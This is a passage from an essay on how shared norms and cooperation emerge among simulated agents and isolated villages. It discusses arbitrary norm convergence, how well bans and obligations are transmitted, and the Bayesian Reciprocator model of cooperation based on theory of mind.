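Agents can also create shared norms by assuming that they already exist. Three newcomer agents started with no norms and came to agree on some by watching one another and trying out possible rules. Nobody punished anyone, but the agents had a built-in dislike of breaking any norm they believed in. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. Agents can therefore start with the same correct general idea, that groups have norms, and use it to settle on arbitrary ones.

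Some rules were also much easier to pass on than others. In a population where newcomers gradually replaced older agents, a ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while the obligations tended to disappear even with lifetimes of 600 steps. Everyone had to observe the ban, but only agents in a particular role had to meet each obligation, so newcomers had fewer examples of each obligation to learn from. Ease of learning might therefore make isolated groups more alike by favouring simple bans that apply to everyone.

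### Whether particular norms could still be predictable

The best defence of convergence on particular norms appeals to how often each norm arises across many isolated villages. One village's rule is weak evidence about the next village's, but a large enough sample would reveal these frequencies. If 80 out of 100 such villages divided the catch equally, a visitor could be about 80% confident of finding equal division in the next. That frequency would be close to a natural latent between two large batches of villages, since either batch would be enough to estimate it.

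There is some evidence that groups are more likely to settle on some norms than others. In a summary of their research, Köster and colleagues mention an earlier study in which artificial agents had to keep a river clean. The agents could have divided it into territories, but they learned to take turns, as human players also did. Respect for possession also recurs across human societies, though people disagree about what counts as possession. But we can't infer from either finding which norm is more likely in most of the choices that newcomers face, and the two villages' opposite turn-taking customs would still be equally likely. Even a newcomer who knew which rule was more likely would have to check, because following a rule that most villages share could be an offence in this one.

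### Cooperating by inferring what others want

Strangers might sometimes be able to cooperate without learning local rules at all. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator that pays attention to what others are trying to achieve. It values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by *B*, its degree of belief that the other player has the same values as itself:

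utility = own payoff + Σ (*B* × other player's payoff).

Suppose Ann is a Reciprocator and can give up 1 point so that Bob gets 3. Reciprocators start with a *B* of 0.5, so Ann values helping at −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is positive, so she helps. If Bob then acts selfishly and *B* falls below a third, she stops. She also considers what Bob believes about her. If she had already refused to help him, his refusal might be retaliation, so she treats it as weaker evidence that he is selfish.

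Tit-for-tat requires a definition of which move counts as cooperating, but a Reciprocator requires only the payoffs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested Reciprocators in games whose costs, benefits and number of options changed every time. In simulated populations that also included selfish agents and unconditional altruists, Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three rounds. They also succeeded when nobody met twice, provided enough others could see what happened. But cooperation broke down when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Reciprocators outcompeted tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver under most of the conditions tested.

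This is closer than the enforcement inequality to what people usually mean by cooperation, since a Reciprocator cares about its partner's welfare and doesn't just respond to penalties. A learner could use it to predict that a stranger with the same values will help in an unfamiliar game, even before the two share any rule.

Its main weakness is that it cooperates fully only with agents it recognises as its own type. In the simulations, its initial beliefs covered the types it would meet. Outside the simulations, Ann might meet someone who also wants to reciprocate but gives less weight to other people's payoffs, and she would have to assign him to a type that doesn't fit. She could also misread a local custom. If she visited the village where the older partner exploits the younger on odd-numbered rounds, she would probably take the older partner's first move as a sign of selfishness, though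 everyone there would expect him to return the favour in the next round.
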